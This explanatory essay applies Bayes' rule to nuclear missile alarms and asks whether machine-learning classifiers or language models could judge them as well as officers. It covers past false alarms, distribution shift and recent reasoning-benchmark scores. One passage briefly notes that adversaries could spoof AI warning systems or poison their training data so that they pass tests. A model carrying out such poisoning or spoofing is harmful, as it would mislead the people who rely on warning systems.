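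## How does background knowledge change what an alarm means?

The same missile alarm can be almost certainly false in one month and quite possibly real in another, even if the screens look identical. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives the size of the difference. Its simplest form uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

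odds of an attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The prior probability is how likely an attack seemed before the alarm, and it can be expressed as odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if an attack is under way than if it is not. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds by ten, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

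Context enters this formula in three places. News of a diplomatic breakdown changes the prior. Knowledge of the other side's strategy changes the numerator of the likelihood ratio, because it affects what a real attack would probably look like. Knowledge of one's own equipment, including last night's maintenance, changes the denominator, which is the chance that the screen would look like this without an attack.

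### A worked example

Nobody has measured most of the numbers that the formula needs. Every figure in this example is an assumption:

- In calm times, an attack comes once in 1,000 years on average.
- In a crisis month, the chance of an attack is 10%.
- Serious false alarms come twice a year, in calm and crisis alike, and a real attack always sets off the alarm.
- A raid of only five missiles has a likelihood ratio of 0.02. This would be right if 1% of real attacks and 50% of false alarms looked that small.
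- Radar misses a real attack in 5% of cases and reports a non-existent one in 1%. Its errors are independent of the satellites' errors.

On a day in calm times, the odds of an attack are 1 to 365,000. The chance of a false alarm that day is about 1 in 183, so the alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 183. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 2,000 that the alarm is real, a probability of about 0.05%. In the crisis month, the odds of an attack on any one day are roughly 1 to 300. The likelihood ratio is still 183, but the odds that the alarm is real are about 0.6 to 1, a probability of about 37%.

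| Evidence | Chance that the attack is real, calm times | Chance that the attack is real, crisis month |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm alone | 0.05% | 37% |
| The alarm shows only five missiles | 0.001% | 1.2% |
| Five missiles, and radar detects nothing | 0.00005% | 0.06% |
| The alarm (size unknown), and radar confirms it | 4.5% | 98% |

The radar figures apply only once real missiles would have climbed above the radar's horizon. Before then, as when Petrov made his decision, the radar screen would be blank whether or not missiles had been launched, so a blank screen has a likelihood ratio of 1.

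Only the false-alarm rate, of these assumptions, has much of a record behind it. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) used the same NORAD conference counts as Marsh, which never exceed two threat assessment conferences a year. The 10% is much more speculative. Their central estimate was one American-Russian crisis in 50 years, which amounts to counting only the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that crisis did not end in an attack. When they combined such estimates into a yearly probability of nuclear war by mistake, their 90% range was 0.02% to 7%. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a Stanford paper, describes probabilities estimated from so little evidence as "fuzzy".

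The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but the gap between calm and crisis is robust. If the chance of an attack in the crisis month were 1% instead of 10%, the alarm would still have about a 6% chance of being real, more than 100 times the chance in calm times.

The result for five missiles depends on how the assessor expects the adversary to attack. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) describes the Cold War argument for striking first, that it might paralyse the enemy's command and destroy most of its nuclear weapons. Five missiles could hardly do that. But if an assessor believes that one attack in five would open with a few missiles, rather as Russian officers may have feared in 1995, the likelihood ratio rises from 0.02 to 0.4, and the chance of a real attack in the crisis month rises from 1.2% to about 19%. Petrov, who put the odds of a false alarm at about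 even, must have started from a higher prior than the one in this example or given less weight to the small number of missiles.

### Political tension as a third sensor

During the Cold War, NORAD formally considered political context when assessing warnings of an attack. Barrett and colleagues explain that strategic intelligence, meaning what analysts knew of the other side's intentions and preparations, worked somewhat like a prior probability. They quote Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, who found that NORAD in effect gave it the same weight as infrared satellites or ground radars. Positive indications from any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Blair saw a danger that high tension and one false alarm could together convince NORAD of a Soviet attack.

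On the assumptions of the worked example, a single alarm during a crisis means an attack is 37% likely, which is far from high confidence. Counting general tension as a full sensor would overstate how strongly it indicates an attack. The rule is easier to defend if the intelligence was specific, such as evidence that the other side was preparing particular missiles for launch.

NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor before an attack, and in a nuclear crisis it would have treated an unexplained outage as a sign of an attack. This reasoning can be sound, because an enemy has a motive to disable a radar just before firing. An assessor therefore has to know whether a silent radar is working and detecting nothing, which is evidence against an attack, or has suddenly gone dead, which may be evidence for one.

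### When two sensors count as one

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two sensors is valid only if their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. In a 1987 essay, Ashton Carter, later US defense secretary, argued that redundant sensors are very unlikely to give false reports on the same day unless they can fail from a common cause (summarised in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2018).

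Suppose that a satellite and a radar each falsely report an attack in 1 case out of 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1 case out of 10,000, so agreement between them has a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. Now suppose that one computer processes both streams, and that in 1 case out of 200 it fails and puts imaginary missiles on both displays. Both displays will then be wrong in about 51 cases out of 10,000, and the likelihood ratio drops to about 200. Improving the sensors would barely help, because the computer causes about 50 of those 51 errors.

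In 1980 the American system had some protection against this, because some sensors reported directly to the other command posts as well as to NORAD. According to Hart and Goldwater, these were the satellites and the radars watching for submarine-launched missiles. All other sensors sent data only to NORAD. For missiles launched from the Soviet interior, SAC would have received the radar confirmation it needed through the computer system that might be at fault.

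Extra screens add even less information than extra sensors. In November 1979 the false attack also appeared at the Pentagon's alternate command centre in Maryland, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, but the matching displays all showed the same single error. It was more informative when the displays disagreed in June 1980, because a real attack would have produced the same numbers on every display.

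*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) builds this into a mathematical model for intelligence analysts. The model treats sources that depend on one another as a single source. It also treats each source's credibility as unknown and revises it as reports come in, so a new report can change how much an analyst trusts earlier reports from the same source. An assessor who works this way can become less sure of an attack as more missiles appear on the screen, if the pattern suggests a computer fault.

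### Would an AI have believed the 1979 simulation?

Herbert Lin uses the 1979 alarm to argue that AI could make warning more dangerous. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), he imagines an AI that combines all early-warning sensor data to determine whether an attack is under way. He thinks it would "almost certainly" have judged the 1979 simulation, which he describes as a training tape, to be a real attack, because a realistic tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. Only an assessor able to look outside the sensor data could tell that the warning was false.

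The argument is correct if the simulation replaces every input. In 1979 it did not, because the satellites and radars still showed no attack. An AI that read those sensors directly could have found the same contradiction the officers found, without looking outside the sensor data.

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) describe automation as often brittle and less able than people to consider the broader context when reacting to events. They note that rule-based systems can only follow the rules they have. A rule of this kind is enough to check whether a display matches the sensors.

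An AI connected only to NORAD's computer would have been in a much worse position, because its verdict would have depended on its prior and on what it knew about tests. Suppose, in addition to the earlier figures, that a convincing mass raid appears in every real attack but in only one in 100 false alarms. The AI should then put the chance of an attack at about 5% in calm times, even though the raid looks real, and at about 98% in the crisis month. Lin's prediction therefore fits an AI that has no prior, or one that sees the simulation during a crisis.

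If the AI knew that technicians were running an attack simulation that day, and that such a simulation had a 10% chance of leaking onto the live screens, the crisis figure would fall from 98% to about 3%. The officers in 1979 did not have that information, and an AI would have had it only if someone had arranged to supply it.

Brown's report acknowledged that people looking at the same screen had the same difficulty. The National Security Archive gives a more alarming version, in which NORAD concluded eight minutes after the missiles appeared that an attack was under way. Brown stated that the conference had dismissed the attack in under six minutes. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both, people could not judge the alarm from the screen alone.

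Lin's argument is strongest when false data enters at the sensors and every feed agrees. The 1979 incident was similar, but not an example of this. Comparing feeds would not expose the error in such a case, so an assessor would need the exercise schedule or a channel that bypasses the corrupted equipment, such as a telephone call to the crew at a radar site. Officers already have such channels, but a machine's designers would have to build them in.

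### The cost of expecting nothing

A low prior protects against false alarms by making every alarm less believable, including a true one. Under the assumptions for calm times, 1,000 years would bring 2,000 false alarms and one real attack. An assessor who dismissed every alarm would be right 2,000 times out of 2,001 but would miss the real attack. After the 1979 incident, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that false alerts of that kind were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

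Pearl Harbor is the best-known case of someone using background knowledge to dismiss signs of a real attack. Radar operators on Oahu detected the Japanese aircraft on the morning of 7 December 1941, and an officer assumed that they were American bombers due from California. His knowledge of the schedule was accurate, since those bombers were on their way. In 1995, by contrast, the same sort of knowledge would have helped operators correctly identify the Norwegian rocket.

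Naval intelligence had missed a subtler sign in the ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Blum and Paté-Cornell describe how American listeners intercepted no radio signals they could attribute to the Japanese carriers, and analysts reported "nothing to indicate Fleet out of home waters". But the silence was itself evidence, because a fleet approaching Hawaii would try to avoid detection, whereas analysts expected plenty of radio traffic around Japan's Pacific island territories. An American study had warned in March 1941 that a Japanese raiding force might reach Hawaii without any notice from intelligence.

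An Army analysis in July 1941 listed five likely Japanese objectives and left out Hawaii. If an assessor gives a possibility a prior of zero, no evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Blum and Paté-Cornell knew what had happened, and their reconstruction still needed 103 probability judgements (more than half of them repeats) just to describe the fleet's intentions. Analysts in 1941 would have had to make those judgements without knowing which ones mattered.

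An enemy can also exploit a low prior expectation of attack. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* suggests that an attacker might persuade watch officers that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere was a meteorite, or cause false alarms beforehand to make them less willing to declare an emergency. The enemy also partly controls the prior, because a country planning a surprise attack has good reason to choose a calm month. A machine that learned from a long record of false alarms would have the same weakness, and the enemy might be able to study how it responded.

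### How likely must an attack be before anyone acts?

Bayes' rule gives a probability but does not tell anyone what to do with it. That depends on the harm from each kind of error. Acting makes sense when

odds of an attack > harm of acting on a false alarm ÷ harm of failing to act on a real one

Starting bomber engines uses fuel and might alarm the other side. Leaving the bombers on the ground in a real attack could mean losing them. If that would be 10,000 times as harmful as starting the engines needlessly, crews should start them whenever the chance of an attack exceeds about 0.01%. After an alarm in calm times the chance is 0.05%, which is high enough. On these figures, SAC's reaction on 3 June 1980 was defensible, at least until its staff had compared the display with the sensors.

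Launching missiles is different, because a launch on a false alarm starts a nuclear war. Suppose a leader considers such a launch ten times worse than failing to launch during a real attack, perhaps because submarines would survive to retaliate. To justify launching, the odds of an attack must then exceed 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. In calm times, when an alarm leaves the odds of an attack at 1 to 2,000, reaching that threshold would take further evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 20,000. In the crisis month, a ratio of about 17 would be enough. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* proposes a test of this kind for decisions about war, combining the prior probability of an attack with the probabilities of detection and false alarm.

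Real procedures may also require less evidence in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues assume that the United States and Russia would both wait for satellites and radar to indicate an attack in normal times, but might launch on a warning from only one type of sensor when tension is high. They acknowledge that the actual policies are uncertain. Marsh found that accidental war was not very probable if a country waited for both types of sensor, but significantly more likely if it did not.

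The motive for relaxing the standard is that waiting for a second type of sensor leaves less time to decide. In an appendix, Barrett and colleagues estimate that a president would have about 20 minutes to respond to an attack by land-based missiles if one type of sensor is enough, and about 15 if he waits for the second. For missiles from nearby submarines, their central estimates are about three minutes with one type and almost no time with two. NORAD's ordinary warning conferences took perhaps three and a half minutes on average to resolve a doubtful signal, so even a routine check could take longer than the president has in the submarine case.

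A country can change this threshold without improving its assessors. Lin notes that a country that gave up its silo-based missiles would not need to launch them before they were destroyed. Waiting would then be less dangerous. Governments do not always compare the two errors openly. A writer in War on the Rocks criticised an American Nuclear Posture Review for assuming the danger of a surprise attack without weighing it against the greater risk of a mistaken launch that comes with training for a quick response.

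Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the job of determining whether an attack is under way from the job of responding to it. The formula supports this separation, because the probability depends on evidence and the threshold depends on what a leader values. Software can combine the two jobs. A program that displays "attack" applies a threshold its designers chose, perhaps without any leader's knowledge. If it reported a probability instead, the people responsible could set the threshold themselves, provided that its probabilities were accurate.

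### What an assessor needs

To interpret an alarm, a human or machine needs a sound prior estimate of how likely an attack is and a model of how the particular adversary would attack. It must also keep considering the possibility that its own inputs are wrong. A machine could take the prior estimate from intelligence analysts or from forecasts, including those by other AI systems. The model of the adversary is harder to supply and to check. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Soviet leaders doubted that an attack would come without warning but were prepared to strike first if they believed an American one was imminent. An assessor in Washington therefore also had to consider how American alerts looked to Soviet leaders.

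The hypothesis that an alarm comes from faulty inputs has to cover more than known faults. After the alarm of 3 June 1980, engineers changed NORAD's program to recognise the same error if it recurred. The error recurred three days later, and the new program did not identify it immediately, as Brown told the president in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

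## Can a system trained on past data handle a signal unlike any in it?

The program that NORAD's engineers changed in June 1980 checked for one fault they had already seen. A machine learning classifier is more flexible because it can handle cases that differ somewhat from all its training examples. But it may fail when the difference is large, and some of the most important examples for nuclear warning do not exist.

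### How a classifier learns to recognise a missile

An infrared satellite detects a hot spot and tracks it. Software turns the track into a list of numbers, called features, such as the object's infrared brightness, speed, shape and altitude. To build the training data, people label many old tracks as missiles or as something else. They may know which label is correct because a government announced the launch, or because radar followed the object until it came down.

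Training starts from arbitrary settings. The program gives each example a score, compares the score with the label, and shifts its settings slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds the scores match most of the labels, and engineers test the result on labelled tracks they kept out of training. In service, the classifier usually keeps its settings fixed. It gives each new track a score between 0 and 1, and the software treats the track as a possible missile if the score exceeds a threshold the designers chose. A low threshold misses fewer missiles but lets more false tracks through.

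The US Space Force wants to filter out false missile tracks, and Northrop Grumman has been developing software to do this. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, writes that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The software compares dozens of features in real time. In a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it removed 80% of the false ones and kept all the real ones.

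At that rate, operators would see about 240 false tracks for each real one instead of 1,200. That would greatly reduce their workload, but passing the filter would be only weak evidence that a particular track is real. If every real track passes and one false track in five does too, the likelihood ratio is only 5. The perfect record on real events may also rest on few cases. If the study had the same mix as everyday operations, it included only about 83 real events, too few to rule out a miss rate of a few per cent.

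Descriptions of the software differ on what it does with a low-scoring track. Sodders, who wrote for the Space Force command that funded the project, says it will reduce the number of false events presented to operators. John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that the system would show operators a doubtful track with a warning that it does not look like a real missile. The difference matters most for unfamiliar signals. Operators can disagree with a warning, but nobody can correct a mistake about a track the software has hidden.

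The Space Force expected to accept the software for operational use by the end of March 2025. Reim likewise reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that it would enter service at the satellites' ground stations that year. Neither the Space Force nor the company appears to have said publicly whether it did.

### The missing examples

Some kinds of training data are plentiful. Countries regularly test missiles and launch satellites, and recent wars have added many launches of shorter-range weapons. Early-warning satellites also record plenty of harmless heat, from wildfires to sunlight reflecting off clouds. Such reflections are known to have caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983, so designers can include examples of them.

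There are no recordings of a nuclear attack. At a January 2025 debate, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as *PONI Live Debate* (2025), Paul Scharre asked what training data anyone would use for nuclear war and answered, "Thankfully, we don't have one."

His point applies more to assessment than to detection. A missile with a nuclear warhead burns the same fuel as the same missile in a test, and it climbs in much the same way. A classifier that only has to recognise missiles can therefore learn from tests. Tests do not show how many missiles an attacker would fire, from where, in what order, or what else he would do to confuse the defenders. An assessor needs to know those things, and there are no examples from which to learn them. (Officers have none either.)

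Examples of equipment faults are also scarce, and engineers usually repair a fault once they understand it. Recorded faults are therefore the least likely to recur in the same form, and the next serious one may come from a new computer or a connection nobody thought to check.

Almost all the data come from peacetime, so the other large gap is crisis conditions. In a crisis, both sides may disperse forces, jam signals and use weapons they have kept secret. Stengel said that when a country introduces a new weapon, the company has to add it to the training scenarios so that the system "knows about it". Until then, the classifier can identify the weapon only by its resemblance to older ones.

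Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can happen without a crisis. Stengel noted that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so a new satellite can change the data even when nothing on the ground has changed.

A change in how common real missiles are can also make a classifier's scores misleading. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of missiles and false tracks, so that it has enough missiles to learn from. It then gives a new track a score of 90%, which means the odds that the track is a missile are 9 to 1 if half of all tracks are missiles. In everyday operations, with 1,200 false alarms for each real event, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 1,200, a probability of about 0.7%. Engineers can correct the score if they know the true ratio, but they would not know it on the first night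 of a war.

### Simulated attacks

Designers can fill some of the gaps with simulated data. They write a program that calculates how a missile would accelerate, how bright its exhaust would be and what a satellite would record. They can check these calculations against real test launches, but they have no way to check the assumptions they must also make about what the attacker would do.

Suppose every attack in the simulation involves hundreds of missiles. The classifier will learn that a launch of five missiles is not an attack. It would have given the right answer in 1983, but it would also dismiss a real attack that opened with a single missile. Both answers would come from the designers' assumption about how attacks begin, and an operator who saw only the score would not know that.

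Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who argued against Scharre in the CSIS debate, sees modelling and war games as good uses for AI in the nuclear enterprise. She pointed out that the agency responsible for American warheads has invested heavily in supercomputers to model the effects of nuclear weapons. That work rests on known physics and decades of measurements from nuclear tests, but no equally reliable equations describe what a government will do in a crisis.

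Mixing simulated and real data is also risky. If all the examples of attacks are simulated and nearly all the harmless examples are real, a classifier can do very well in training by learning to recognise simulator output, because simulated background noise never quite matches a sensor's. It might then give a real attack a low score because the data look real, or give a very high score to a simulation that leaked onto live screens, as one did in 1979. Engineers can reduce this risk by simulating harmless events with the same program and adding recorded noise to every simulation, but they cannot test the result on a real attack.

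### Why an unfamiliar object can get a very high score

One might expect a classifier to give a middling score to something it has never met. Often it does the opposite, for reasons that a small invented example can show. Suppose that a classifier uses only brightness and speed, scaled so that 0 is the average of the training tracks and 1 is a typical distance from the average. Training has produced this formula:

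z = 2 × brightness + 3 × speed

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

| Object | Brightness | Speed | z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical missile | 1 | 1 | 5 | 99.3% |
| Typical false track | −1 | −1 | −5 | 0.7% |
| Exploding fuel depot, unlike anything in training | 10 | −1 | 17 | Over 99.9999% |

The explosion hardly moves, yet it scores higher than a typical missile. The formula draws a line between missiles and false tracks and measures how far an object lies on the missile side. It does not measure how far the object is from all the training examples. Modern neural networks use far more complicated formulas, but they can make the same kind of confident mistake.

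Scharre told the CSIS audience that AI systems are "effectively blind" outside their training data. A confident mistake is worse for an operator than no answer, which would prompt him to look elsewhere. He would have good reason to ignore a confidence score of 50%, but a score of over 99.9999% looks like strong evidence.

### Detecting what is unfamiliar

Engineers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. The simplest check measures how far a new track is from the training examples. In the invented example, a rule that rejects any feature more than four typical distances from the average would catch the fuel depot. Another method is to train several classifiers on different samples of the data. They tend to disagree more about unfamiliar tracks than about familiar ones, where training pushed them all towards the same answer. When a check finds an unfamiliar track, the software can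 abstain, giving no verdict and passing the track to an officer.

When the system abstains, officers have to spend time examining the track themselves. If a check wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary tracks, officers would have about 65 extra tracks a month to examine, or roughly two a day. They could manage that in peacetime, but in a crisis many unfamiliar tracks could arrive together, when officers had only minutes to deal with them.

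The check also cannot distinguish false tracks from real ones when their features are identical, however well it is engineered. Suppose a new kind of computer fault produces tracks with exactly the same features as ordinary missile tests. A check that flags 1% of ordinary tracks will flag about 1% of these too, and it could catch more of them only by flagging more ordinary tracks. A realistic attack simulation, like the one in 1979, poses this problem for any check that examines one track at a time. Solving it requires information from another source, such as a direct line to the satellites.

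Such a check is also difficult to test, because engineers can only try it on unfamiliar inputs they have collected or imagined. Suppose it catches 95% of meteors and burning oil wells, none of which appeared in training. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the check would catch a fault nobody has thought of.

A check can correctly flag a signal as unfamiliar without showing whether the attack is real. A real mass attack would be unfamiliar to a system trained only on peacetime data, and so would a fault that filled the screen with imaginary missiles. If the check flags both equally often, the flag has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not help to tell them apart. Mineiro counts spotting deviations from a pattern among the things machines do best. She may well be right, but someone or something still has to work out what caused the deviation.

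An adversary could also look for inputs that the system misjudges. Scharre warned that enemies might spoof AI systems or corrupt their training data in ways that leave them working normally in tests. The system's accuracy on past tracks would then be a poor guide to its accuracy during an attack. Dual phenomenology gives some protection against this.

### Is novelty a problem for all AI?

In the debate, Scharre argued much more broadly that AI systems do not understand context and are "terrible at adapting to novelty", while people can respond flexibly to new conditions. A nuclear crisis is new and depends heavily on context, so he expects AI to fail catastrophically in one. Worse, officers might have come to trust it because it worked well in peacetime.

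He supported this with the example of self-driving cars, which have hit concrete barriers and parked vehicles after driving well elsewhere. *ChatNC3*, a Breaking Defense report on the debate, also reports his point that these cars had abundant data from real roads, while nuclear warning has no comparable data. The comparison is less convincing for detection, because physics limits how a ballistic missile can fly, whereas almost anything can appear on a road. It is more convincing for the politics of a crisis, which vary at least as much as traffic.

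Scharre's other example, the American Patriot air defence system, is closer to missile warning. In 2003 this highly automated system shot down two friendly aircraft. Its operators were nominally in control, but in his view they did not understand what the system was doing in an unfamiliar environment. People can also misread a situation when their computers are right, as the crew of the Vincennes did in 1988.

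In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin argues on more theoretical grounds that machine learning is statistics at its root. It can find patterns in existing data that people have missed, but its results only reorganise or reinterpret what is already known. He considers AI no better equipped than people to deal with "unknown unknowns", the things nobody knows to look for. People can sometimes intuit or speculate about them, he writes, while AI relies entirely on data and explicit frameworks.

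Both arguments apply well to a fixed classifier. It has no input for the reasons that made Petrov doubt the alarm, and its settings stay the same however unusual the situation is. Scharre is right about this kind of software when he says that an AI in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was trained to do".

These arguments apply less well to a language model. Petrov combined things he already knew about first strikes and new equipment, and did not need a new idea about nuclear war. Neither did Slemon when he asked about Khrushchev in 1960. Even if Lin is right that AI can only reorganise what is known, reorganising it might have been enough in both cases.

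Whether Petrov's reasons lay outside the training data also depends on the system. A classifier trained on missile tracks has no examples of strategic reasoning, but a language model's training data contain many discussions of first strikes and faulty equipment. They also contain Petrov's story, so a model that dismisses a replay of the 1983 alarm may only be repeating the known ending. The replay would therefore be a poor test of how the model handles a new situation.

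### Results on unfamiliar puzzles

A better test would use problems that the model cannot have read about. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs public tests of machine reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions or a stated goal. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, while the best AI model scored 0.37%.

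The scoring made the gap look larger than a simple count of games solved would have. It divides the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players by the number the model takes, then squares the result. A model that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1% for that level, even though it finished. Still, one score on this test was below 1% in March, and far higher scores followed within months.

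| Reported | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup let Astra carry forward the notes it selected. The other setup preserved its internal reasoning between steps and condensed older material in long games. ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules.

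Scores may have risen further since. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the standard setup in December. It also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in that setup and 100% in the one that preserves reasoning.

Much of the progress on these tests came from models that work through a problem at length before answering. Models that skip this step still did poorly in March 2026, even on the oldest version of the puzzles. Scharre's statement that AI cannot respond flexibly to new conditions is therefore no longer true of the best models in general. It may still be true for particular kinds of novelty, including those that matter most in missile warning.

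Some of the improvement may also reflect familiarity with this type of puzzle. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public before Anthropic developed Opus 5. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In a game built on common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in a game that combined rules in a less usual way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results fit training on data from the same genre, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. Astra is newer still, so the same doubt applies to its score.

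In an earlier experiment with Duke University, testers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a hand-crafted harness, which is software around the model that helps it with a task. With it, the model scored 97.1% on an environment the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Engineers who design warning software around the famous alarms of 1979 and 1983 could likewise end up with a system that handles those cases very well but fails on the next one.

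A model's score also depends on its setup. Astra's best score differed by about 37 percentage points between the two setups, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* shows a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol once the software stopped discarding the model's reasoning after each action. A score for a model on its own is therefore weak evidence of how a complete warning system would perform. The armed forces would have to test the model with the software, data feeds and memory it would use in service.

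Missile warning is also harder than these puzzles in several ways. Each game has consistent rules and a solution that people have found, but a real alarm may not contain enough information for anyone to tell what it means. A game's screen always shows the true state, while a warning display may be wrong because of a fault or enemy interference. Players of ARC-AGI-3 need no knowledge of politics or military doctrine. A mistaken move in a game usually adds only a few extra actions, so a high average score can hide the rare confident mistake that would matter most in nuclear warning.

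The puzzles do not settle Lin's argument about unknown unknowns either. Working out a game's rules is a kind of discovery, but the designers already know them. Faisal reports that the foundation is preparing a successor that will test whether AI can create new ideas, which Lin doubts, as well as apply known ones.

The puzzles also let a model experiment, because it gets the result of each move and can use it to reject a wrong theory. A language model assessing an alarm could do the same only if its designers had given it access to the separate channels that officers use to check alarms.

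## Can a language model be given an officer's background knowledge?

A language model can learn some of a watch officer's background knowledge in training, and people can supply more by putting documents in its context window. A search tool can also find documents and copy the relevant parts into the window, and a memory tool can save notes from one session and load them into later ones.

| What the officer knows | How a model could get it | What it would probably lack |
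|---|---|---|
| Nuclear doctrine | Training, for anything published | Secret war plans |
| The adversary's habits | Training for the older history, search of intelligence files for the rest | Files it is not cleared to see |
| This week's politics | Search, or a briefing placed in the window | Private talks between leaders |
| Tonight's maintenance and exercises | Logs and schedules placed in the window | Work that nobody logged |
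| Quirks of the equipment | Manuals, fault reports, memory of earlier alarms | Faults that people noticed but did not record |
| Reliability of colleagues | A record of how often each site's reports proved right | Impressions from working together, or a hesitant voice on the telephone |

NORAD's record-keeping shows how a gap in the records would affect a language model. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no record of false data from its computers, so a model would have had no fault history to search. Officers who saw the displays malfunction on 28 May could at least remember it. By contrast, the Soviet training launches near the Kuril Islands, which helped officers interpret the warning of March 1980, were probably in the files. A model could also have found grounds for Petrov's distrust of his satellites in the engineers' test reports, provided the engineers had been candid about the weaknesses.

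Secrecy is a separate obstacle. The armed forces can run a model on a classified network, but intelligence agencies also restrict many secrets to small groups of readers. In 1988 American agencies put their fullest account of RYaN, a Soviet programme for detecting preparations for a nuclear attack, in an annex that very few people were allowed to read. A more widely read estimate from that December still repeated the old doubts about Soviet fears. A model with access only to the estimate would have been badly informed, as most officers were. Giving one model access to every secret would solve that problem, but anyone who broke into the system could then reach them all.

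### Training and the context window

Training adjusts billions of numerical settings so that a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text, but it doesn't give the model a set of documents to consult. The model reproduces facts more reliably if they appear often in the training data than if they appear once. It usually can't identify the source of a fact, and it may blend similar events. Training also gives it no information about events after its developers collected the data.

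Text in the context window stays available word for word, so the model can quote it and point to the line it came from. But the window is much smaller than the training data, and it starts empty in each new session unless software refills it.

Developers measure both stores in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As an illustration, someone who talked without a pause at 150 words a minute, eight hours a day, 200 days a year, would produce about 144 million words in ten years, or roughly 190 million tokens.

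| Store of text | Tokens | Compared with ten years of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Window of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 1 million | About ten working days |
| Window that Meta advertised for Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 10 million | About half a working year |
| Ten working years of continuous speech | 190 million | – |
| Training data of Alibaba's Qwen3 models (2025) | 36 trillion | About 190,000 times as much |

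A transcript of an officer's career would not fit in a context window of this size. No officer remembers all 190 million tokens, though, because people forget most of what they hear. Some of what an officer knows was also never put into words.

Judging a single alarm requires far less background knowledge. A million tokens is about 1,500 pages, which would probably hold the night's maintenance log, the exercise calendar, the latest intelligence summaries and several equipment manuals. Software could load all of this before any alarm arrived, so reading it need not use up the few minutes available. Choosing the right pages in advance is harder. Before a faulty circuit caused false alarms in June 1980, hardly anyone would have thought to include its manual, because the circuit sent routine test messages.

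A search tool can supply a missing fact only if the model searches for it. In 1960, a model with such a tool could have found in any newspaper that Khrushchev was in New York. But it would have looked up where he was, the question Slemon asked, only if it had learned in training why his location mattered.

### Finding the right line in a long document

A document in the context window helps only if the model finds the relevant line and connects it with the alarm. Early models often failed at this. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave models up to 30 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. The models did best when that document was near the beginning or end, and worse when it was in the middle.

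Newer tests make the search harder. One, MRCR, fills the window with a long conversation that contains several nearly identical requests, such as eight for a poem on the same subject, and asks the model to reproduce the answer to one of them. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6's score on the eight-request version fell from about 93% with 256,000 tokens of text to 76% with a million. Models are clearly getting much better at this, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released four months earlier, had scored 18.5% with a million. A warning centre's log poses a similar difficulty, because hundreds of entries describe routine tests of the same radar and only tonight's entry matters.

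Finding a line is harder still when it shares no words with the question. In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) gave models a text mentioning, for example, that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and asked which character had been to Dresden. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. At that length, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half what they had on short texts. An assessor trying to explain 200 missiles on a screen faces the same problem, because the relevant log entry might record only that a technician replaced a card in a communications rack, with no mention of missiles.

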